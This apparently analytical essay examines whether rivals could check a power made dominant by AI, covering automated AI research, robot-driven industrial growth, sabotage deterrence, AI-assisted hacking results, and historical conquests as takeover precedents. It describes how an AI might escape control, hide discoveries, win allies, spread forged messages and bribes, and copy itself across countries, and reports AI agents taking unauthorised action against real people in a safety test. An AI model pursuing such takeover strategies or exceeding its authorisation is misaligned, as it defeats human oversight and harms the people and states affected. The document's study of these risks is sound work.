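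Suppose a project consists of five tasks of two to four hours each, and the agents' chance of success on each task is independent of the others. Agents would have finished the whole project alone less than 0.1 per cent of the time in March (0.23^5) and about 2 per cent of the time in October (0.46^5). People would still have been needed for nearly every project in October, even though agents could do almost half the tasks. But if the success rate for each task reached 90 per cent, agents would finish 59 per cent of projects alone. Someone who counted only the projects that agents finished alone would therefore see almost no progress for a long time and then a great deal.

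At some point, computing power may become the scarce input. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes a September report in which OpenAI warned that computing power could hold research back more as other bottlenecks shrink. Researchers were already running a record number of experiments each, but they also had more computing power, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from AI agents.

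A survey in OpenAI's November report gives a rough idea of how well intelligence can replace other inputs. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest researchers see the agents as a partial replacement for both.

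### Could the machines build more machines?

So far *K* has stayed fixed or grown slowly. But if AI could run robots, laboratories and factories, it could add to *K*. In the earlier example with ρ at −1, output could never exceed 2*K*, which was 2 because *K* was 1. If *K* doubled every year, that ceiling would double too. After ten years it would be about a thousand times higher, even though intelligence was still no better at replacing equipment.

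Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast physical production could grow if AI could do all the cognitive work people do and also operate robots. He says current systems are far from doing all that cognitive work. His estimate uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work and the economy put its output into building more machines, production could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

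Today's economy can't grow this fast because there wouldn't be enough workers for the extra factories. Robots would remove that limit, and they might be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder's estimate uses the production methods of 2017, so it doesn't depend on new inventions. The doubling time would rise to nearly two years without fossil fuels, and to 20 months if half of all output went to people's needs.

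Starting from the present economy would take longer, because it has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in two more.

The tables show only what factories buy, so they leave out things like the unwritten knowledge of a chip factory's employees. Without that knowledge, a robot workforce could have all the right equipment and still produce faulty chips. Binder argues that people freed from other work could do the tasks that still need humans. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is reasonable for tasks many people can learn, such as driving a forklift, but less convincing for a task that only a few thousand technicians understand.

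*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. Production of industrial robot arms, a much older business, was doubling only every eight years. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, and current world output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

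They then suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If ten million robots each worked 168 hours a week as productively as a person, they would do the work of about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's workforce. If their number doubled every year, ten million robots would become a billion in less than seven years.

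Denain and Rivière assume that human managers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots, so a superintelligence might do better. Output of particular goods can grow very fast, as when American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. But that growth came partly from taking over car factories, and an entire economy can't expand by taking factories from other industries. Doubling the whole economy every year would be unprecedented, though not physically impossible, so Binder's figure is better read as the speed of a mature robot economy than as a forecast for the first few years.

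More laboratories would also help with delays, up to a point. Suppose a discovery takes five experiments of three months each, and each has ten possible results that determine which experiment comes next. Run one after another, they take 15 months. An AI with enough laboratories could finish in three months by running every experiment it might need at the same time, but that would take 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 experiments. If it could work out in advance that only two results were likely at each step, it would need just 31. Intelligence and capital can each save time, and they save much more together. But experiments can't run at the same time when one needs the cells or animals that the last one produced. Running experiments in parallel also can't shorten a study of whether a drug keeps people healthy for ten years.

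As long as machines can't do everything, the people who do the remaining tasks have some bargaining power. Binder observes that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this has helped keep governments accountable. A ruler with an automated economy could manage without relying on citizens, much as some rulers who live off oil revenue already do. People would lose this bargaining power gradually, over the years it took to build the robots and power stations, and construction on that scale would be hard to hide.

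## Do others react in time to check a rising power?

Rivals who saw a robot economy being built would have a few years to respond, and one of the best-known theories in international relations predicts that they would. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that no world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after its own survival. States therefore tend to balance, arming or allying against whichever of them is strongest.

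Waltz contrasted states with politicians competing for a party's nomination. Once one candidate looks likely to win, the others usually hurry to offer support, because losing doesn't endanger them and the winner may reward them. A state that loses may cease to exist, so Waltz expected weaker states to balance by joining the weaker side. His theory predicts that states tend to balance but not how long they take, and in many historical cases nobody stopped a conqueror in time.

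### What balancing requires

Rivals can check a rising power only if they notice the threat, work out who is behind it, fear it more than they fear one another, and act before it is too strong to stop. Any of these can fail. For example, if a company bought up a high street through a dozen firms with different names, the other shopkeepers might not realise they had a common rival until it owned most of the street.

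Even rivals that see the danger may leave it to others to contain a rising power. Suppose any three of five rivals could together contain a leader. Each of the five would gain 10 from containment, whether or not it helped, and each one that helped would give up 3.

If exactly three states help, each helper ends up with 7. A helper who withdrew would save 3 but lose 10, because two can't contain the leader. The two who stay out get 10 and have no reason to join, so this is an equilibrium. Nobody helping is also an equilibrium, since a state acting alone would lose 3 and achieve nothing. No other number of helpers is stable, because each helper would do better to stop if there were only one or two, or if there were four or five and the others could contain the leader without it.

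So each rival's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Its help changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four help, and helping is worthwhile only if the chance of this is above 30 per cent. If it thinks each of the others is 50 per cent likely to help, the chance is 37.5 per cent and it should help. If it thinks each is 30 per cent likely, the chance is about 26 per cent, and it should stay out because the effort will probably fail. If it thinks each is 80 per cent likely, the chance is about 15 per cent, and it should stay out because the others will probably succeed without it.

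A treaty that took effect only when three states had signed would remove the risk of acting alone, though each state might still wait for three others to sign. Delay makes the problem worse. Once the leader is so strong that all five rivals must help to check it, a rival should join only if it thinks each of the others is at least 74 per cent likely to join. If the leader grows stronger still, helping is pointless because even all five together could not check it.

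In AI, the United States and China are each large enough to act against the other without waiting for allies, so free-riding matters less. They would have more trouble knowing when to act.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a rival were building an AI that could dominate a great power, that power would threaten to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attacker can expect devastating retaliation. A state could begin by secretly interfering with a project, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

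Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, emphasise that sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, stops a project before it becomes dangerous. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who carried out the attack. They consider AI projects easy targets because the hardware costs billions of dollars, the data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and most AI companies have poor security. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be a large fleet of AIs designing their successors without human involvement.

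But the threat may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. It could also rebuild a damaged data centre or train its models elsewhere. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

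Wildeford and Delaney add that a state that had fallen behind might steal the leader's model. A reader replied that theft is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is less likely than bombing to start a war, but it would leave two countries with a dangerous AI. That would reduce the risk of one country dominating the other and increase the risk of somebody losing control of the AI.

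Spies may also look at the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. R1 had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models.

False alarms could be just as dangerous. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and spies flag 90 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 200 projects, they would flag 9 real bids and 19 harmless projects. A state that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one about two times in three.

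Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They want governments to reduce the dangers by discussing what would provoke sabotage and by inspecting one another's data centres. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as better than a race with no rules, but the inspections would need a lot of cooperation between states that are threatening to attack each other.

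The arrangement also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if companies protected these projects well against hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Yet companies have good reasons to improve their security, since thieves could exploit the same weaknesses as a rival government.

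Some researchers at the think tank RAND would rather make sabotage less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with restraint and assurances on both sides. A country that expects to survive its rival's lead has less reason to attack early. In the Cold War, missile submarines similarly gave each side less reason to strike first, because they could survive a surprise attack. But resilience protects people only if the leader's advantage is small enough for others to survive.

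### Could the leader calm its rivals?

A country that is ahead may want to persuade its rivals that they don't need to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if other countries feared that its AI would let it destroy their independence.

Their model is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a war now would do each side 30 units of harm, and American domination would do the rival 100. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent. For domination to happen, AI has to be able to give a country a large enough advantage, and the United States has to be on course to get that advantage and want to use it against the rival. If the rival thinks each of these three conditions is 70 per cent likely given the ones before, the overall chance is 34 per cent and it attacks. If diplomacy lowers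 only the last figure to 60 per cent, the overall chance is 29 per cent and it doesn't. So modest reassurance could prevent a war when the rival is unsure.

A rival that feels certain about the first two is much harder to reassure. Suppose the leader spends 20 on a gesture of goodwill. A peaceful leader would pay this to avoid a war that costs 30. But an aggressive leader who valued domination at 100 would pay it even more readily, because it would still come out 80 ahead. The rival therefore can't learn from the gesture which kind of leader it faces.

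A penalty that the leader faces only if it breaks its promise is more convincing, but here it would have to be at least 100. Damage to the leader's reputation probably wouldn't be enough, because voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and other governments can do little to a country that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Even this might fail, because a country made rich by AI might not care about losing the chips, or might seize them as it attacked.

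Intentions can change too, especially when a new government takes office or an existing one realizes that nobody can stop it. The same measures could also make balancing less likely when it is needed, because a leader planning to dominate its rivals would benefit most from seeming harmless.

### When would both sides prefer to pause?

Rivals could also agree that neither will take the lead. People often assume self-interest rules this out, because whoever stops will lose to whoever continues. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model of two states that each choose to race or pause.

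Winning safely is worth 1. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, which costs both states an amount *C*. In one version, a safe loser gets nothing, the states are equally capable, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. With *C* at 5, the model's formulas give each state these average results:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
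|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by copying the other, so both racing and both pausing are equilibria, although both states prefer the pause. Below that range, racing is the only equilibrium, and above it, pausing is. If the states are twice as uncertain about what it takes to build a superintelligence, racing improves their odds less, and the limits of the range fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

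The result shows that a race isn't inevitable even between purely selfish states. But a state in the model can still win when both pause, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. The model also has only two states, which choose once, and leaves out the problem of checking whether the other side has paused.

The outcome depends on how bad political leaders believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues think leaders' concern is rising, and cite public polls, warnings from researchers and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. So far, though, governments have mostly continued to compete while founding these institutes, as the model would predict if leaders still put *C* fairly low.

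### Balancing against a state or against its AI

All this assumes that a state keeps control of its AI, as believers in dominance expect. Amadori and colleagues contrast them with people who expect the AI to escape control. Other states would have different allies in each case. If a state uses its AI for conquest, its engineers and soldiers are working against the states trying to stop it. If the AI is acting on its own, the state that built it has as much to lose as everyone else, and it controls access to the data centre.

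In other ways, an AI is harder to balance against than a state. A state has a capital and borders, but an AI that had copied itself onto computers in many countries might have no single place to attack. Satellites can spot a data centre, but they can't show whether the system inside will keep obeying its operators. Two hostile countries that relied on AI for their defence might each be afraid to switch it off, even if they had begun to distrust it, because they feared each other more.

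People sometimes notice and react. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its tests, and staff contained the incident within about an hour, according to its *Incident Report*. These agents were much weaker than a superintelligence, which might hide its actions until it was too late.

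*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a more permanent form of balancing, in which people, states and firms check AI systems much as the branches of a government check one another. All three would need to keep some power that doesn't depend on the AI. Other AIs could help, provided the AIs didn't collude.

### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that in AI takeover stories attackers improve while defenders hardly do. His example in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which an AI becomes almost godlike and kills most people with engineered diseases. Buterin thinks a world with such advanced technology would also have much better ways to clean air, detect infections and treat them. He also expects defenders to win in cybersecurity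 eventually, because developers can use AI to find and fix flaws in their programs.

Computer security offers evidence because attackers and defenders both already have capable AI. Results that AISI published in December 2026 suggest that attackers are improving very quickly. Two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network that had taken five months to build, and they did so the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, and AISI had expected no public model to succeed in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while AISI reports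 that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

But the conditions favoured the attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off and that no person or AI was responding to alarms, although the network's computers had automatic protection. One important Windows defence was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also smaller than most real ones. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into, though they still had no passwords.

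The results were less one-sided in a test on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

The missing defenders matter most for whether people can react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a run of that length starting at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at about 9:30 on Saturday morning. A team watching overnight might stop it, but a company that checked its alerts on Monday would be more than a day too late. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, says such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders respond quickly enough.

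In November 2026 CyberScoop reported, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks since September. The agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The assessment is encouraging, but it covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it is most likely to miss the stealthiest ones.

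After AISI published its results, Haigh gave mostly familiar advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He advised organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, keep backups, and watch for intruders. But he wants them to do this much faster, and to fix known flaws within hours instead of days.

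AI can help with part of this. In 2025, OpenAI was already testing Aardvark, a tool that searches programs for flaws and suggests repairs, according to IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*. If attackers and defenders have the same tool, a developer can run it before releasing a program, so attackers who run it later should find little that the developer missed. This supports Buterin's expectation for new software, but old software is harder to protect. An AI might find a flaw in a hospital's scanner in an hour and write a repair in another hour, but the hospital may have to wait weeks for the manufacturer to approve it.

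The defenders' tool also has to be nearly as good as the attacker's, because a better AI will find flaws that an older one overlooked. Buterin's objection is therefore strong when the attackers are criminals using last year's models, but weaker when the attacker is the most advanced AI in the world, especially if the defenders' best tool is another copy of it.

### How much warning would there be?

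Suppose rivals can contain a leader until it is four times as powerful as it is now. If its power doubles every year, they have two years to notice, agree and act. If it doubles every month, they have two months, or one if it can hide the first doubling. A government could launch a cyberattack or cut off a data centre's electricity within a month, but it could hardly negotiate a treaty in that time.

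Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Even then, an AI would need time to turn its new intelligence into power. Rivals would probably see new factories and armies coming, but stolen passwords and secret discoveries would give much less warning.

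Defenders can start reacting before an attack, as a recent discovery in cryptography shows. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had told the US government first and were keeping their methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both moved up their own switch to newer encryption, to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged that the most sensitive American networks make the same change sooner. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and affected codes now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

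Defenders could respond this quickly because they had prepared for a different danger. The US standards agency began looking for new codes in 2016 because it was concerned that quantum computers would one day break the old ones, and it published the first new standards in 2024. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect these standards. Without the new standards, people would have been warned but would have had nothing to switch to. But new codes can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and may be able to read later.

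The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that when one developer makes such a discovery, others might soon do the same. But the world got this warning because both companies chose to give it. An AI that found a similar weakness while pursuing its own aims would have strong reason to keep it secret, and defenders might then learn of it only after another AI found it or an attack took place.

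## Conquests, failed conquests and the nuclear monopoly

Newcomers have sometimes become too strong to stop before the people around them understood the danger. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, and in August 1521 he captured the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled several million people. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the conquistadors to support their case. People who expect rivals to check an AI can point to the alliances that defeated Napoleon. To compare such cases fairly, we need to ask of each how large the challenger's advantage was and of what kind, who reacted and how quickly, and what decided the outcome.

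### Three small expeditions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, made the conquistador argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). He was responding to the view that an AI could take over only if it first became stronger than the rest of the world combined. Besides Cortés, his examples were Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He took his figures from Wikipedia, but later read three histories and stood by his conclusions. The historian James Lockhart, who traced Pizarro's men individually, also counted 168.

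| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, larger still | Several rich trading states, some with more cannons |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors by the final siege | Some of the Inca generals | Local forces in many campaigns |
| Disease | Smallpox struck during the war | An epidemic struck before he arrived | Played no part |
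| Time taken | Capital fell after two years | Emperor captured in the first year, last resistance ended after 40 | About seven years |

The Spaniards had horses, steel and guns, which nobody in the Americas had faced before. These helped a great deal but did not make the Spaniards invincible. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo points out that their guns took two minutes to reload and that they mostly fought with swords. Many of them swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

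He doubts that 500 local warriors with the Spaniards' equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He infers that the Spaniards had some other advantage, and guesses that it was better strategy and diplomacy, learned from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, and a decade later Pizarro did much the same to the Inca emperor, who had never dealt with such invaders.

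An AI would have no experience of conquest beyond what it had read, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. His cases can't show that it would, because the Spaniards aren't generally thought to have been more intelligent than the Aztecs. Most accounts of Spanish cunning also come from the Spaniards. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards presented the conquest as a just war and the people they conquered as childlike, so the Aztecs may have been less naive than they appear.

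The people they attacked fought back quite effectively. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital with heavy losses, but he had already been living there for more than seven months. In 1536 Manco Inca, the Incas' puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, partly by trapping them in mountain passes where horses were little use. But he couldn't retake Cuzco, the Inca capital. By then the Spaniards had had four years to find allies and bring in more men.

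### Allies and epidemics

In the final siege of the Aztec capital, about 1,000 of Cortés's soldiers were Spanish, at most one in 80. So it is misleading to say that a few hundred men defeated an empire. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk, citing Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, added that the peoples of Mexico were already looking for allies against one another and trying to balance against the strongest local power.

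The most important of these allies were the Tlaxcalans, who had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. From their point of view, the fall of the Aztec capital was a success, because they had brought down the power they feared most with the help of a small band of foreigners who looked much less dangerous. Mexico is usually treated as a case of failed balancing, but the Tlaxcalans did balance successfully against the Aztecs, though the Spanish turned out to be the greater threat.

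Kokotajlo thinks winning allies is the skill at issue. He describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which a challenger starts small and uses each victory to gain allies for the next fight. Similarly, Robert Clive won the battle of Plassey in Bengal in 1757 against a far larger army by persuading the enemy's commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. He did this even though the East India Company had told him to keep out of local politics.

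This seems right but incomplete. An AI that offered one government an advantage over another would be following Cortés's example, and it wouldn't need its own army. But Cortés didn't create the hatred of the Aztecs that won him his allies. He also depended on Malintzin, an enslaved local woman who interpreted for him and helped him understand the people he was dealing with. An AI's success with this strategy would depend partly on how hostile its potential allies already were to each other. Those governments would have one advantage over the Tlaxcalans, because they would know what Cortés did.

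The other common objection concerns disease. Several of Kokotajlo's readers, including Matthew Barnett, argued that he had greatly understated its importance. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his taking power. A few years before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war. One reader added that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, after they had quinine to protect them against malaria. Africans already had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

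Kokotajlo replied that even a 90 per cent loss of strength would leave the conquistadors hugely outnumbered. If the Inca empire had ten million people, there were about 60,000 for each of Pizarro's men, and a 90 per cent loss would still leave about 6,000. But this assumes that strength falls in proportion to population. An army that loses a tenth of its men and all its officers may lose most of its ability to fight, and an empire in the middle of a civil war can't easily act together, whatever its size. Kokotajlo at one point limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading more history, but it seems well justified for Mexico and Peru.

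Afonso is his best answer, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. They had better ships and perhaps better cannons, but no overwhelming advantage. Afonso also achieved less than the other two. He wanted ports rather than empires, and even so he failed several times. In 1510 he was wounded in a failed attack on Calicut and lost Goa soon after taking it, though he recaptured it that November. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, which Portugal needed to close the Red Sea to its rivals. His fleet could choose where to fight and sail away from a losing battle, which helps explain how so few men held so many ports. The large inland states remained outside his control. An AI with this kind of advantage might control a few valuable things, such as shipping or computer networks, without ruling everyone who used them.

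### Napoleon and the seven coalitions

Revolutionary France had larger advantages than any of these expeditions. It had about 25 million people, conscripted soldiers instead of hiring mercenaries, taxed the whole country more effectively, and promoted officers for ability. It also had Napoleon, who rose through this system and won most of his battles.

Other states reacted almost immediately but took a long time to succeed. Between 1792 and 1815 they formed seven coalitions against France, and the first five failed. Austria, Prussia and Russia each spent part of that time allied with Napoleon. According to Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), in 1810 France was on the verge of dominating Europe for good.

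In 1812 Napoleon invaded Russia with about 600,000 men and lost most of them. Prussia and Austria changed sides the next year, and the sixth coalition took Paris in 1814. The political scientist John Vasquez concludes that overexpansion, rather than balancing by other states, defeated Napoleon. Hui thinks neither explanation is enough, because anyone who wants to dominate a continent must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so what matters is how well prepared they are when they do it. About half of France's army in Russia came from allies, who could desert. France also had trouble governing what it conquered, while Britain was rich enough to pay other countries to fight.

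Her explanation seems better than either of the simpler ones. The disaster in Russia gave Napoleon's enemies an opportunity, but someone still had to take it. If Prussia and Austria had stayed loyal, he might have had years to rebuild.

The coalition also found a way to deal with Napoleon's talent. In 1813 its commanders agreed to retreat from any army he led in person and to attack those led by his marshals. This worked because he could only be in one place at a time. An AI could put a copy of its best general in charge of every army, so its enemies could not pick out armies with weaker commanders.

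### How Qin defeated its rivals

China had a system of competing states more than two thousand years before Napoleon. For about three centuries it worked much as believers in balancing would expect. Hui describes six bids for domination, two of them by the state of Qi, that all failed because rivals joined forces or the leading state overreached. The seventh succeeded in 221 BC, when Qin defeated the last of its rivals and its king became the first emperor of China.

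Qin was weaker than the other great powers until 356 BC, when it started a series of reforms. The advantage it gained was mainly in organisation. It conscripted men throughout the country, gave land to registered households and then taxed them heavily, replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability, and extended its administration down to individual villages. Many of these ideas came from its rivals, especially Wei, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

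Hui counts 95 wars involving a great power between 356 and 221 BC. Qin started 51 of them and won 47 of those. Its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times, and the six main rivals fought one another in 27 wars. They wanted land, and taking it from a weak neighbour was easier than defending that neighbour against Qin.

They also had trouble seeing which state was most dangerous. For decades Qi looked at least as threatening as Qin, and Qin became the obvious threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC. The allies had balanced against the wrong power, as the Tlaxcalans would do eighteen centuries later. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) suggests that this is a general danger, because states that join forces against an old leader may clear the way for a new one.

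Qin used lies and bribes to make cooperation among its rivals harder. In 312 BC its king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon an alliance with Qi. The king of Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and Wei's king dismissed him. The rivals never formed another effective alliance.

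By 257 BC Qin held about half of the system's territory, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match it. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states could not recover. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the six one at a time, using bribes to keep them from helping one another.

The sociologist Dingxin Zhao objects that early Chinese states used self-defeating methods too, which makes the contrast with Europe less sharp than Hui suggests. *Serving All under Heaven* emphasises the role of intellectuals, who denied that the separate states were legitimate and so prepared people for a single empire long before anyone created one. If that is right, Qin's rivals were weak partly because many educated people no longer thought those states were worth preserving.

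Qin took 135 years to get from its first reforms to complete victory. Its rivals had far more time to respond than most people expect to have with AI, but they did not use it well. Forged messages, targeted bribes and well-timed rumours would also be much easier for an AI than they were for Qin.

The good record of balancing in these earlier failures is only partly reassuring. Suppose rivals have an 85 per cent chance of stopping each bid for domination. Their chance of stopping seven in a row is 0.85^7, or about 32 per cent. After rivals had stopped six bids, the system would look very stable, but the seventh would still have a 15 per cent chance of succeeding.

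Qin's power did have limits. Its first emperor worked and taxed his subjects so hard that they rebelled soon after his death, and the dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, 15 years after unification. But the collapse did not save the states Qin had conquered, because although rebels briefly revived some of them, the Han dynasty then reunited the empire.

### Is balance the normal outcome?

Europe and China had similar systems that ended in opposite ways. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) brings together eight case studies to find out which result is more typical. They range from Assyria and its neighbours in 900 to 600 BC to East Asia in AD 1300 to 1900, and the others cover Greece and Persia, Rome, India, China and the Americas.

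For each system, the researchers asked whether one state came to dominate most of it, and whether other states had tried to prevent this by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying the leader's methods. The second question is useful because states might try hard to balance and still lose. An alliance counted as balancing only if its members were trying to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. Joining that state to fight a local enemy did not count.

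Wohlforth and colleagues found that the evidence didn't fit any theory in which state systems tend towards balance. In the companion book, Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony", or the dominance of one state over the others. Besides free-riding and uncertainty about threats, they blame domestic politics, since a state may be unable to make necessary reforms if powerful people at home would lose from them. Rulers who govern conquered land well can also conquer more easily, because each new province adds to their strength.

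This study uses "hegemony" to mean controlling other states' foreign policies across most of a system of states, which is weaker than world domination. Even Rome had independent neighbours, such as the Parthian empire. Korea and Vietnam kept their own rulers under Ming China's leadership, whereas Qin conquered and annexed its rivals.

The choice of cases may have influenced the result. Great empires leave more records than systems of small states that stayed independent, so historians know more about places where one state came to dominate. None of these systems had nuclear weapons, which now let a weaker state do terrible damage to a stronger one. Still, *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009), a review of four other books on the subject, also concludes that there are strong reasons to doubt that international relations naturally tend toward balance, although a weaker version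 of the theory might survive.

Older empires were limited partly by outside help for their opponents, a limit an AI might not face. Kaufman and colleagues note that Europe repeatedly avoided domination because new powers at its edges, such as Russia and later the United States, joined the contest. If the contest already covers the whole planet, no outside powers are left to join.

The other limit is distance, because messages took months to cross a large premodern empire and governors could become rivals. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk observed that large empires before modern times rarely grew much beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached roughly 110 million, split up within a generation. An AI could send a message around the world in a fraction of a second. It is less certain that its copies would stay loyal to one another, though they would start with the same aims.

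### A monopoly the United States barely used

In the cases so far, the side with the advantage wanted to conquer. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, but it did not try to use them to rule the world. Its lead was smaller than it sounds, which weakens the common argument from this case that a decisive lead need not result in domination.

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* puts the American stockpile at 6 warheads in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. Some other counts are much lower, at 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Many of these weapons were sets of parts that specialists still had to assemble. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

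In September 1945 American planners estimated that destroying the Soviet Union's main cities would take at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. Even by Gartner's higher figures, the United States passed 123 only in 1949, the year its monopoly ended. The stockpile reached 31,255 in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), but by then the Soviet Union had thousands of its own.

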